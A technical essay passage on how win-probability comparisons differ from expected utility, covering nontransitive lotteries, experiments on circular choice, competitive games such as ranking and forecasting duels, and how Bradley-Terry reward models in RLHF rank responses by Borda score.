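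X wins by 1 in five states and loses by 5 in the sixth, so the two lotteries have the same average. Shifting the payoffs one more place gives a lottery that beats X in five of the six states, and repeating the step produces a circle of six lotteries, all with the same distribution. Someone who will receive only one of these lotteries and considers only their own payoff has no reason to care which one they get.

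Montes and colleagues consider it an advantage that win probability accounts for such dependence, whereas stochastic dominance uses only the separate distributions. This helps someone in a contest who needs to know who will win, but it is a drawback if win probability is meant to represent how much good each option does.

Comparisons of language models usually have shared states, because a judge sees two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the six states are prompts and the payoffs are the utilities of two models' responses. Model X then wins 83% of the comparisons but is no better on average for a user with a random prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt is still sensible, since otherwise one model might get the easier questions. It would cause no error here if the judges also recorded the margins, because these add up to zero and so show that the models are equally good on average.

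When one person judges both options, the two scores are linked in the same way. Suppose there are six equally common types of user, and X is slightly better than Y for five of them and much worse for the sixth. If every user compares both options, X wins five times out of six. If one random group scores X and another scores Y, the two sets of scores can look the same. The win rate therefore depends on how the evaluator pairs the scores as well as on how good the options are.

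### Blavatskyy's axioms

In *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, Blavatskyy (2006) derives this rule for choosing between independent lotteries from axioms of solvability, convexity, symmetry and "fanning-in". An earlier working paper derives the same rule from five axioms that are easier to compare with those of expected utility.

Three of the five axioms are standard. Completeness means the person can compare any two lotteries. Continuity means that if lottery A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The third is that the person prefers a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates. The five axioms do not include transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

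Expected utility also requires independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. The most-probable-winner rule violates this. One lottery pays a medium outcome for certain, and another pays the best or worst outcome on a coin flip, so each wins half the time. If each lottery then has a separate 50% chance of paying the best outcome instead, the riskier one wins 37.5% of the time, loses 25% and ties otherwise. If the replacement is the worst outcome, the safer lottery wins 37.5% of the time and loses 25%.

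Blavatskyy therefore weakens independence. Suppose there are two pairs of lotteries, and a person is indifferent between the lotteries in each pair. Suppose also that the shift in probabilities that turns one lottery into the other is proportional in the two pairs. Then the person must remain indifferent when the pairs are mixed together. One consequence, called betweenness, is that any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one.

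The fanning-in axiom is new, and Blavatskyy concedes that it is arguably the least intuitive of the axioms. It applies when nearly all the probability is on the best outcome or on the worst one, and it makes the differences between the remaining outcomes almost irrelevant. When the person otherwise gets the best outcome, a 1% chance of the worst outcome is as bad as a 1.01% chance of the second best, even if the worst is ruin and the second best is a small disappointment. When the person otherwise gets nothing, they prefer a 1.02% chance of £1 to a 1% chance of £1 million.

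This happens because the rival lottery is near the same extreme. When both lotteries nearly always pay the best outcome, any lower outcome loses, and how much lower it is hardly matters. When both nearly always pay nothing, any prize wins. Blavatskyy describes the person as infinitely risk-seeking near the best outcome and infinitely risk-averse near the worst. The person gambles when behind and plays safe when ahead, since a rival that nearly always gets the best outcome is hard to beat.

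The name comes from a diagram whose axes are the probabilities of the worst and best of three outcomes. Lines connect lotteries that the person finds equally good. Under expected utility the lines are parallel, and under the most-probable-winner rule they converge. Blavatskyy proves that with only three possible outcomes the rule is transitive for independent lotteries, so a circle needs at least four outcomes. When the lotteries depend on the same states, three outcomes are enough. If A pays 3, 1 and 2 in three equally likely states, B pays 2, 3 and 1, and C pays 1, 2 and 3, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two of the three states. The same numbers can describe three voters ranking three candidates, which is why *The voting paradox … with a single voter* (Butler and Blavatskyy, 2019) treats the two problems together.

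### Fishburn's utility and regret theory

Since the rule can go in circles, no single score for each lottery can represent it. The mathematician Peter Fishburn developed a more general representation that scores pairs. Let X pay outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, and let Y pay yⱼ with probability qⱼ. The person prefers X when

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ w(xᵢ, yⱼ) > 0,

where w(x, y) is the advantage of getting x rather than y. The function is skew-symmetric, which means that exchanging the two outcomes reverses its sign. The whole expression is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the probabilities of each lottery. Expected utility is the special case in which w(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and the sum then separates into one score for X minus another for Y. For the most probable winner, w is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

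Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, has the same structure. It assumes that people anticipate how they will feel when they see what the other option would have paid, and that a large gap between the payoffs hurts disproportionately more than a small one. The theories differ in how they weigh a large gap against the two smaller gaps that make it up.

| Theory | w(x, y) when x is better | Weight of one large gap against two smaller ones |
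|---|---|---|
| Most probable winner | 1 | Less |
| Expected utility | u(x) − u(y) | Equal |
| Regret theory | Grows faster than the utility gap | More |

Regret theory can also produce circular preferences, but often in the opposite direction. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely outcomes. The safe one always pays £10, the medium one pays £15, £15 or £3, and the long shot pays £27, £5 or £5. Someone who wants the most probable winner chooses medium over safe, safe over the long shot, and the long shot over medium. Someone who fears regret may choose safe over medium to avoid getting £3 instead of £10, the long shot over safe to avoid missing the £27, and medium over the long shot to avoid getting £5 when £15 was available. In an appendix to *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020), a version of regret theory with mild risk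 aversion produces this second circle, provided that the same three states determine the payoffs of all three lotteries.

### Experiments on how people choose

Blavatskyy reports that in his 2003 experiment, people tended to choose the lottery more likely to win when both lotteries had the same expected value and the outcomes were shown as equally likely states. He presents the rule as a simple shortcut for lotteries with equal or similar expected values. He also cites an experiment by John Conlisk in which 80% of people took the riskier gamble when the best outcome was very likely, compared with 53% when a medium outcome was very likely. This fits the fanning-in axiom, but other experiments he reviews show the reverse pattern when most of the probability is on medium outcomes.

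Butler and Pogrebna ran a larger test with 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick. The students chose between every pair of lotteries within 11 sets of three independent lotteries, including the £10, £15 and £27 set above. They answered all 33 questions twice, with other tasks in between, and played one randomly drawn question for real money. In the ten sets other than the control, 26.5% of the answers formed a circle, but only 7 percentage points of that were circles in the direction the most-probable-winner rule predicts, while 19 were in the opposite direction.

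The £10, £15 and £27 set produced circles about 59% of the time. Of the 100 people, 26 gave the regret-like circle on both occasions, and nobody gave the most-probable-winner circle twice. The choices also depended on what else was available. People chose the long shot over the safe £10 in 129 of 200 pairwise choices, but in 97 of those 129 cases they ranked the £10 higher when the medium lottery was also on offer.

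Careless answers and changing tastes can also produce circles. Someone who is equally likely to have any of three consistent rankings in mind at each choice can go round in one direction 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. Butler and Pogrebna doubt that this explains their results, because the 51 people whose answers changed least averaged 6.2 circles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6.

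Birnbaum reanalysed the data with a model that separates errors from true preferences. Under this model, people keep the same preferences in both rounds, so any change of answer is a mistake. For example, if people make mistakes on a question 10% of the time, their two answers to it will differ 18% of the time. After this correction, three of the 11 sets still showed convincing evidence of circles, all in the regret-like direction. Across all the sets, an estimated average of 18% of preferences formed the regret-like circle, and 11% formed the circle that the most-probable-winner rule predicts.

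That 11% is weak support for the rule, because a person following it should go in circles in at least eight of the 11 sets, and in three of those eight nobody repeated the predicted circle. Birnbaum rejects the rule as a description of how people choose. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* (Butler, 2020) accepts that the evidence for regret-like circles is more convincing. Regret does not fully explain the results either, because the lotteries were independent, and Birnbaum's version of the theory gives the regret-like circle for the £27 set only when one draw decides both lotteries. People may have compared the amounts column by column, as if that were the case.

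Two later experiments used shared states: one marble drawn from a single urn decided both payoffs. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gave 22 people each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven had circular preferences at least part of the time, and only one fitted the most-probable-winner rule. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, tested 220 students on the four sets that had produced the most circles. After correction for errors, about 1% of preferences followed the most-probable-winner circle and 2% followed the opposite one.

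Shared states should have made it easier to spot the lottery more likely to win, since a person only has to count colours. But the most common pattern was to choose the safer lottery each time. Birnbaum suggests that the smaller number of sessions, or some extra questions with an obviously better answer, may have reduced circular choices. The low figure also agrees with older evidence from Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, who reconsidered more than 20 studies of people and animals in 2011 and found no unambiguous case of circular preferences.

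Few people, then, seem to use the rule for money gambles in general. They may still use it to choose between lotteries with nearly equal expected values, as Blavatskyy suggested. These experiments are a poor test of that suggestion, because Butler and Pogrebna deliberately avoided such lotteries.

### The money pump

The best-known objection to circular preferences is that a trader can exploit them. Suppose a person has a ticket that pays whatever die B shows, and a trader offers a ticket on die A in exchange for B and a fee of 0.9. When A beats B, the margin is at least 1, so A still wins 5/9 of the time after the fee, and a person who prefers the more likely winner accepts the trade. For the same reason, they pay 0.9 to exchange A for C, and another 0.9 to exchange C for B. They now have their original ticket and are 2.7 poorer. After six exchanges they have paid 5.4, which is more than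 the ticket's average payoff of 5.

The person might avoid this loss by looking ahead. Together, the three exchanges replace B with B minus 2.7, which the most-probable-winner rule rejects, so the trader succeeds only if the person judges each exchange separately. But looking ahead doesn't help in the shared-state example, where there is only one exchange. The person will pay 0.9 to swap Y for X, even though the two have the same distribution, because X minus the fee still beats Y in five of the six states.

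Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, discuss a related penalty, which is that whoever sets the order of the choices can control the result. Someone who wants the person to end up with die B can first offer A against C, so that the person picks C, and then offer C against B. They reply that circular choices don't always bring such penalties, and that a penalty is a nuisance but does not prove the choices irrational. They argue that in some settings a person could know about the circle, think it over and not be embarrassed by it.

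The three portfolios provide such a setting. In the scenario that Butler and Pogrebna take from Butler and Blavatskyy, a person is rewarded for choosing the portfolio that earns more over the next year. Someone who has chosen medium over safe and safe over the long shot might rely on transitivity and choose medium over the long shot. That choice wins only 4/9 of the time, while choosing the long shot, which breaks transitivity, wins 5/9 of the time.

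This is a good defence of circular choices in a contest, but it doesn't apply to the owner of the dice ticket. The reward for choosing a portfolio depends on beating the alternative, so each pair is a different contest with a different best choice. The ticket pays the number on its own die, and its owner earns nothing extra for beating a ticket they have already given up. If the numbers are utilities, they already include any pleasure in winning or any regret, and the fees are a pure loss.

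Butler sees no point in proposing a general theory of circular preferences, whether based on the most probable winner or on regret, because breaking transitivity outside these special sets would lead to worse choices even for someone who wants to win. At most 1 in 56 sets of the kind he studied has the required structure. He still thinks theories that assume transitivity should state that they don't cover these special sets.

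Another way to escape the circle is to consider all the options at once and choose the one most likely to be the best. Montes and colleagues show that this always produces a ranking. If all three dice are rolled together, A and B each have a 10/27 chance of showing the highest number, and C has a 7/27 chance. But the ranking depends on which options are present: A ranks above C when B is available but below C when B is removed. Montes and colleagues also prove that an option's chance of being the best of all is never higher than its chance of beating any single rival, so an option with at least an even chance of being the best loses to each rival at most half the time.

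## Contests in which every side tries to win

Browne (1999), in *Beating a Moving Target*, works out which portfolio has the best chance of outperforming a benchmark, such as a market index, that moves at random but never reacts to the investor. Rival fund managers do react to one another, as do competing search engines, election candidates and forecasters, so the best choice for each depends on what the others choose.

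### Why each side can secure one half

*Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) describes a general contest in which two players choose from the same set of options and chance then decides the outcomes. Each player's score is the probability that their option beats the other's. One player's score can rise only if the other's falls, so the game is effectively zero-sum.

The minimax theorem implies that such a game has a score v that the first player can guarantee and the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. Since both players have the same options, the second can guarantee v too. The two players' scores add up to 1, so v is one half.

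Guaranteeing one half often requires a mixed strategy, choosing at random among the options with fixed probabilities. With the three dice that beat each other in a circle, a player who always rolls the same die loses 5/9 of the time to a rival who picks the die that beats it. A player who picks each die a third of the time wins exactly half the time whichever die the rival picks, because one of the three pairings favours the player, one favours the rival and one is even. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee one half, and the same is true when the players are language-model policies trained by self-play.

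### The contest of pure variance

Suppose two gamblers each have 1 unit of money and can exchange it for any fair bet, meaning any distribution of non-negative amounts with a mean of 1. Whoever ends up with more money wins. All the bets have the same expected value, so the gamblers choose only how to spread the outcomes.

Keeping the starting unit of money is a bad choice, because a rival can win about 99% of the time by taking a bet that pays 1.01 with that probability and nothing otherwise. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 1980, reprinted 2011) shows that the best bet is a draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 2.

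The proof takes two lines. An amount x beats a uniform draw with probability x/2 if x is no more than 2, and with probability 1 if x is higher, so the probability is never more than x/2. Averaging over the rival's possible amounts gives

P(rival wins) ≤ E[X]/2 = 1/2.

A rival who never goes above 2 wins exactly half the time, however they spread their amounts, while one who sometimes goes above 2 wins less often because the excess adds nothing to the chance of winning. A uniform benchmark makes a win maximizer indifferent to risk, as in the fixed-benchmark case, but here the competition produces the uniform distribution.

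Someone whose utility is the amount of money is also indifferent between the uniform draw and the sure unit, but a risk-averse person prefers the sure unit. If utility is the square root of the amount, the draw has an expected utility of 0.943, compared with 1 for keeping the money, and is worth the same as a sure 0.889. Each gambler therefore loses the equivalent of a ninth of their money and still wins half the time, as they would have if neither had gambled.

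In a later paper, *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (1988), Bell and Cover let one gambler start with more. If the leader has 2 units and the other has 1, the leader's best strategy is to gamble so that the final amount is a uniform draw between 0 and 4. The trailing gambler's best strategy is to end with nothing half the time and otherwise draw independently from the same distribution. The leader then wins 75% of the time. Keeping the 2 units would reduce the leader's chance of winning to just over 50%, because the trailing gambler could aim for slightly more than 2 and succeed almost half the time.

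The players gamble because the payoff counts wins. Bell and Cover also consider a game whose payoff is the expected ratio of one player's money to the other's, and in that game neither player should gamble.

### Investors and candidates

Bell and Cover developed these results for two investors who each want to finish richer than the other. Each chooses a fair bet and a portfolio of stocks. The optimal strategy for each is to make a fair bet that multiplies their capital by a uniform draw between 0 and 2, then put the result in the log-optimal portfolio. This portfolio maximizes the average logarithm of the return and also gives the fastest long-run growth when an investor reinvests repeatedly.

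This works because the average of S/S\* is at most 1, where S\* is the log-optimal return and S is the return of any other portfolio. The rival's wealth, measured as a multiple of S\*, is therefore the payoff of a fair bet or worse, and the proof for the two gamblers applies without change.

Bell and Cover conclude that the short-run aim of beating a rival is compatible with maximizing long-run growth. That aim can still conflict with maximizing expected wealth. Suppose the only investments are cash and an asset that is equally likely to triple or become worthless. Putting everything in the asset multiplies wealth by 1.5 on average. The log-optimal portfolio puts a quarter of the money in the asset and multiplies wealth by only 1.125 on average.

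Myerson (1993), in *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*, applies the same mathematics to campaign promises. Each candidate divides a budget averaging 1 per voter into nonnegative offers to identical voters, and each voter chooses the candidate who offers them more. With two candidates, the only equilibrium is for both to draw their offers uniformly between 0 and 2. The spread that was a gamble for the investors is here inequality among the voters, whom the candidates treat differently only to win.

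In that model the promises only divide a fixed sum, so if voters are risk-neutral, average utility is the same whoever wins. *The Provision of Public Goods Under Alternative Electoral Incentives* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2002) adds a public good that uses the whole budget and is worth G to every voter. If G is above 1, voters are better off on average with the public good. But if G is 1.5, a candidate who promises slightly more than 1.5 to just under two-thirds of the voters, and nothing to the rest, can defeat one who promises the public good.

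When G is between 1 and 2, candidates who care only about winning promise the public good half the time, however valuable it is. Lizzeri and Persico compare this with a proportional system, in which a candidate's reward is their share of the vote. Under that system, candidates promise the public good with probability G − 1. The table gives the results for risk-neutral voters.

| Value of public good (G) | Probability, winner-take-all | Probability, proportional | Average utility, winner-take-all | Average utility, proportional |
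|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 90% | 1.45 | 1.81 |

As G approaches 2, promises of money can beat the public good only narrowly, which is enough to win a winner-take-all election but brings little reward in a proportional one. When G is low, the proportional system does worse, because promises of money can win a large share of the vote.

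When the public good is worth more than 2, both systems always provide it, since no candidate can offer more than 2 to half the voters. The threshold is higher if a candidate can win with fewer votes. In an electoral college, a candidate can win with little more than a quarter of the voters by taking narrow majorities in just over half the districts, and Lizzeri and Persico find that candidates are certain to promise the public good only if it is worth more than 4. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, finds that in plurality elections with K equally serious candidates, all of them promise the public good only if it is worth more than K.

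### The ranking duel

Search engines compete in a similar way when a user wants one page and prefers whichever engine ranks it higher. Each engine has the true probability that the user wants each page, and the user's loss is the wanted page's position in the list. Ranking the pages from most to least likely minimizes the expected loss.

Immorlica and colleagues show that a rival can beat this ordering almost every time. If the rival moves the first page to last place, every other page moves up one position, so the rival wins unless the user wants that first page. With n nearly equally likely pages, the rival wins with probability about 1 − 1/n, which is 99% for 100 pages.

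Dehghani, HajiAghayi and colleagues (2016), in *Price of Competition and Dueling Games*, give an example with three pages, which the user wants with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Listing the pages in that order is best for the user and gives the wanted page an expected position of 0.35 + 2 × 0.33 + 3 × 0.32 = 1.97. Moving the first page to the end worsens the expected position to 2.02, but the new ordering beats the best one 65% of the time.

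The rival's ordering is just as easy to beat, so neither engine can settle on one list. In one equilibrium of this example, each engine puts the most likely page first about 37% of the time, last equally often, and in the middle otherwise. Each of the other two pages also appears first as often as last, though at different rates. Every page therefore has an average position of 2, so the page the user wants is also at position 2 on average, only 1.5% above the minimum. Users get no benefit from the engines' knowledge of which page is most likely, but that benefit would have been small because the pages' probabilities are so similar.

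Other standard methods are less vulnerable. Immorlica and colleagues find that binary search, which searches an ordered list by repeated halving, loses at most 5/8 of the time to a rival designed to beat it. For Huffman coding, a common method of data compression, the worst-case loss rate is between 2/3 and 3/4. In a race, however, the route with the shortest expected time can lose almost every time, for instance to a route that is usually a second faster but occasionally hours slower.

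### What competition costs users

Immorlica and colleagues left open whether competition makes results better or worse for users. Dehghani and colleagues answer this with the price of competition, which compares the worst equilibrium strategy with the best strategy a single planner could choose. For the ranking duel, they prove that the expected cost at equilibrium is at most three times the minimum.

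The bound of 3 holds when there are two engines, both know the true probabilities and rank every page, and the user's loss rises linearly with the page's position. It is a worst-case limit, and the three-page example was far below it.

If the value to the user instead falls linearly with position, and there are at least ten pages, equilibrium provides at least 61.2% of the best possible value. In the worst cases it provides at most 83.3%. If the value falls with position in any other way, such as when only the first few results are useful, the guarantee drops to 25%.

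A guarantee is possible because an engine that puts likely pages in bad positions gives its rival an easy way to win. The rival can copy the list and swap one of those pages into a better position. The rival then wins whenever the user wants that page and loses only when the user wants the page that moved down. An equilibrium strategy can't lose to any such swap, which limits how often it can rank likely pages badly.

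Not every duel has such a guarantee. Dehghani and colleagues construct a data-compression contest in which the value at equilibrium can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible value. The user gets a value of 1 from short codes, almost nothing from medium ones and nothing from long ones. A medium code's win over a long one counts as much as a short code's win over a medium one, so competitors have little reason to provide the short codes that the user values.

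These figures measure the list from one engine. A user who looks at both lists can do better, because the two engines often put different pages first. In the three-page equilibrium, if the engines randomize independently, the better of the two positions of the page the user wants averages about 1.56, compared with 1.97 when both engines use the ordering that minimizes its average position. Immorlica and colleagues raised the possibility that competition could help users this way.

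### Fund managers who are ahead or behind

Mutual funds provide most of the field evidence on risk-taking in contests, because investors put a disproportionate share of new money into the funds with the best results each year. A manager who is behind in June might therefore take more risk to catch up. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) tested this with 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds losing at mid-year raised their volatility more than funds that were winning, and the difference grew over the period.

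In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) found that the effect disappeared when daily returns replaced monthly ones. Busse attributes the earlier result to bias in volatility estimates from monthly data, which arises because daily returns are correlated from one day to the next.

Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) argue in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that researchers should have been studying the leaders. In their model, managers can add risk without penalty up to a limit, and only the fund that finishes first gets a prize. With two funds, the leader always cuts risk and the trailing fund takes as much as possible, as in the normal examples with a fixed benchmark. With three or more funds, the leader cuts risk only if its lead is large enough, because at least one rival is more likely to get lucky when there are several.

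A test of the model used 58,419 yearly fund records from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top fifth of their category at the end of June cut their annualized volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle did. Each extra percentage point of lead was associated with a further cut of 0.63 points. The leaders also cut more when less of the year was left, and the gap between them and the middle funds reached 0.82 points in December.

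But funds in the bottom fifth also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points more than the middle funds, and those furthest behind cut it most. The model predicts that they will take the maximum risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers with very poor results may fear losing their jobs, so finishing last could be worse than finishing second.

Another possible explanation is that funds taking unusual risks early in the year tend to be at the top or the bottom by June, and their volatility then returns to normal. Chen and colleagues reply that the size of the gap matters more for leaders than for trailing funds, and that their results hold after adjusting for exposure to common market risks. This supports the view that leading managers deliberately protect their leads to some extent, but the evidence that trailing managers gamble to catch up is much weaker.

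### Forecasting for a single prize

Forecasting contests show more directly how a prize for winning can reduce the quality of what people provide. Organizers often grade a forecast with the quadratic score, 1 − (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

This changes if only the top scorer gets a prize. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. By reporting 95% instead, they raise their estimated chance of winning to 80%, while their expected score falls only from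 0.84 to 0.8175.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate in this way, towards 0 or 1. In at least one well-documented case, a forecaster did report strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a top-five finish.

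*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster who knows much more than the others should hedge, moving their reports towards the others' reports, even when a contest has many events. Many people had assumed that forecasters would become honest if there were enough events.

Suppose that in each of 32 events one outcome has a 90% chance, and only one forecaster knows which. The others report 50% for everything. If the informed forecaster reports 90% for the likely outcomes, they win when more than 70% of those outcomes occur. If they report 70%, they win when more than 60% occur, so hedging can only improve their chance of winning. The improvement is tiny, since honest reports already win more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who cares only about winning would still hedge, even though it lowers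 their average score from 0.91 to 0.87 per event.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters stay roughly honest when both have a real chance of winning and each is uncertain enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. A very large number of events can undermine these conditions by making the better forecaster almost certain to win.

Exaggerated forecasts can help the organizer. In a model by Lichtendahl and others, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues, who cite the model, reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports.

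Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly the best policy for every possible belief if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. They instead choose the winner by lottery. With two forecasters and one event, each wins with a probability of one half plus half the difference between their scores. The chance of winning then rises linearly with the score, so the same forecast maximizes the expected value of both. In the earlier example, the first forecaster now expects to win 50.5% of the time by honestly reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

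Luck largely decides a contest with one event. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1.

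## Average win rate and the Borda count

An option's win probability in a contest depends on chance and on what the rivals choose, but in a group it can come from disagreement alone. If 60% of people prefer one option and 40% prefer another, the first wins 60% of comparisons even though nobody is uncertain. Average utility then replaces expected utility, and the share of people who prefer an option replaces its chance of winning.

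With more than two options, one way to combine the comparisons is to average each option's win probability against a pool of alternatives. This average is the option's Borda score. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Under his rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that the voter ranks lower.

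The mathematician Donald Saari gives the example of 15 people choosing a drink. Six rank milk first, then wine, then beer. Five rank beer first, then wine, then milk. The other four rank wine first, then beer, then milk. Milk has the most first places, but nine people like it least. Wine is nobody's last choice and gets 19 Borda points, compared with 14 for beer and 12 for milk. Each drink takes part in 30 comparisons, so the average win rates are 63% for wine, 47% for beer and 40% for milk.

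### How a Bradley-Terry fit combines disagreement

When annotators disagree, a reward model combines their preferences into one score for each response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the model ranks the responses by Borda score. The proof assumes that every pair is compared an unlimited number of times and that the model can give each response any score.

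Let p(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y, with p(x, x) = ½, and let r(x) be the fitted reward. Write σ(t) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so that the model predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). The loss for each pair is

−p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x)).

Its derivative with respect to r(x) is σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y), which is the predicted win probability minus the actual one. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero for each response x. If the pool contains m responses y₁ to yₘ, then

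(1/m) Σⱼ σ(r(x) − r(yⱼ)) = (1/m) Σⱼ p(x, yⱼ).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of x. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(x), and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

Developers often add a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit exists. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty only adds a multiple of r(x) to the left-hand side, so the ranking stays the same.

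For the three drinks, the best fit without a penalty gives wine a reward of 0.64, beer 0.18 and milk 0. The fitted model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair of drinks, but it matches each drink's average win rate.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| Wine over beer | 67% | 61% |
| Wine over milk | 60% | 65% |
| Beer over milk | 60% | 55% |

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it independently in 1952. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that the preferences came from a Bradley-Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and others stated the result without that assumption.

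The ranking carries over to the trained policy. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score, and calls this the maximal Borda rule. With the penalty, that response gets the largest proportional increase over its reference probability. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), direct preference optimization has the same problem because removing the separate reward model does not settle whose preferences count.

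Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because they compute all the scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others that if a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons. This never happens with an unrestricted fit, since a response that everyone ranks higher also has a higher Borda score.

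### Percentiles instead of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that shows how the Borda score differs from average utility. Suppose each person always chooses the option with the higher utility. Let uᵢ(x) be person i's utility for option x, and let Fᵢ(u) be the share of the pool that this person likes less than an option worth u, counting ties as half. Then

Borda score of x = average over people of Fᵢ(uᵢ(x)),

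average utility of x = average over people of uᵢ(x).

The Borda score therefore averages each person's percentile for an option. This is the fixed-benchmark formula, except that each person's benchmark is the pool of options as that person values them.

Percentiles compress extreme gains and losses. If a person's utilities across the pool are normally distributed, moving an option from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 34 percentile points, while moving it from two to three standard deviations above adds only 2.

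Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20%, who are low-income students, gain 10. Mentioning it loses 80% of comparisons but changes average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. The fitted reward for mentioning it is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, relative to leaving it out. If the original model mentioned the grant half the time, RLHF with λ = 1 reduces this to 20%, and with λ = 0.5 to about 6%. Raising the low-income students' gain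 from 10 to 1,000 would change the average utility but none of the other results.

Noisy choices narrow the gap, as they did in the medical-error example. If every user follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, high-income users choose the response that mentions the grant 27% of the time, and low-income users almost always choose it. That response still loses 58% of comparisons overall, even though it has higher average utility.

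The two rankings can disagree for reasons other than an outvoted minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a three-option example in which the rankings disagree even though the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair.

| Option | Utilities | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
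| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. B has the highest Borda score because its large majority over C makes up for its loss to A. The people who like A like it far more than B, but they rank it only one place higher.

They also tested the theorem by fitting a reward model to simulated choices among options, each represented by a number a from 0 to 1. If a was below 0.8, the option was worth a to everyone. Otherwise, it was worth 2a to half the people and nothing to the other half, so its average utility was still a. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score. By the percentile formula, an option worth 0.46 to everyone ranks above one worth 2 to half the people and nothing to the rest, although the second has more than twice the average utility.

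Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree when each option's utility is its average plus random variation that is independent across options and drawn from the same distribution. The difference between two such variations must also have some probability of being close to zero, a requirement like the one for symmetric lotteries. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution requirement because opinions vary much more about mentioning the grant than about leaving it out.

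No other way of processing the comparisons can always identify the option with the highest average utility. In one population, half the people might gain 3 units of utility from an option and half lose 1, for an average change of +1. In another, half might gain 1 and half lose 3, for an average change of −1. Both populations split evenly over whether they want the option, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

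### Near-duplicates and the choice of pool

Because the Borda score is an average over a pool, adding an option can change the order of the others. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B and 40% rank B over A. With only these two options, A leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add B′, a slightly worse version of B that everyone ranks just below B.

| Option | Share preferring it to A | To B | To B′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
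| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| B′ | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

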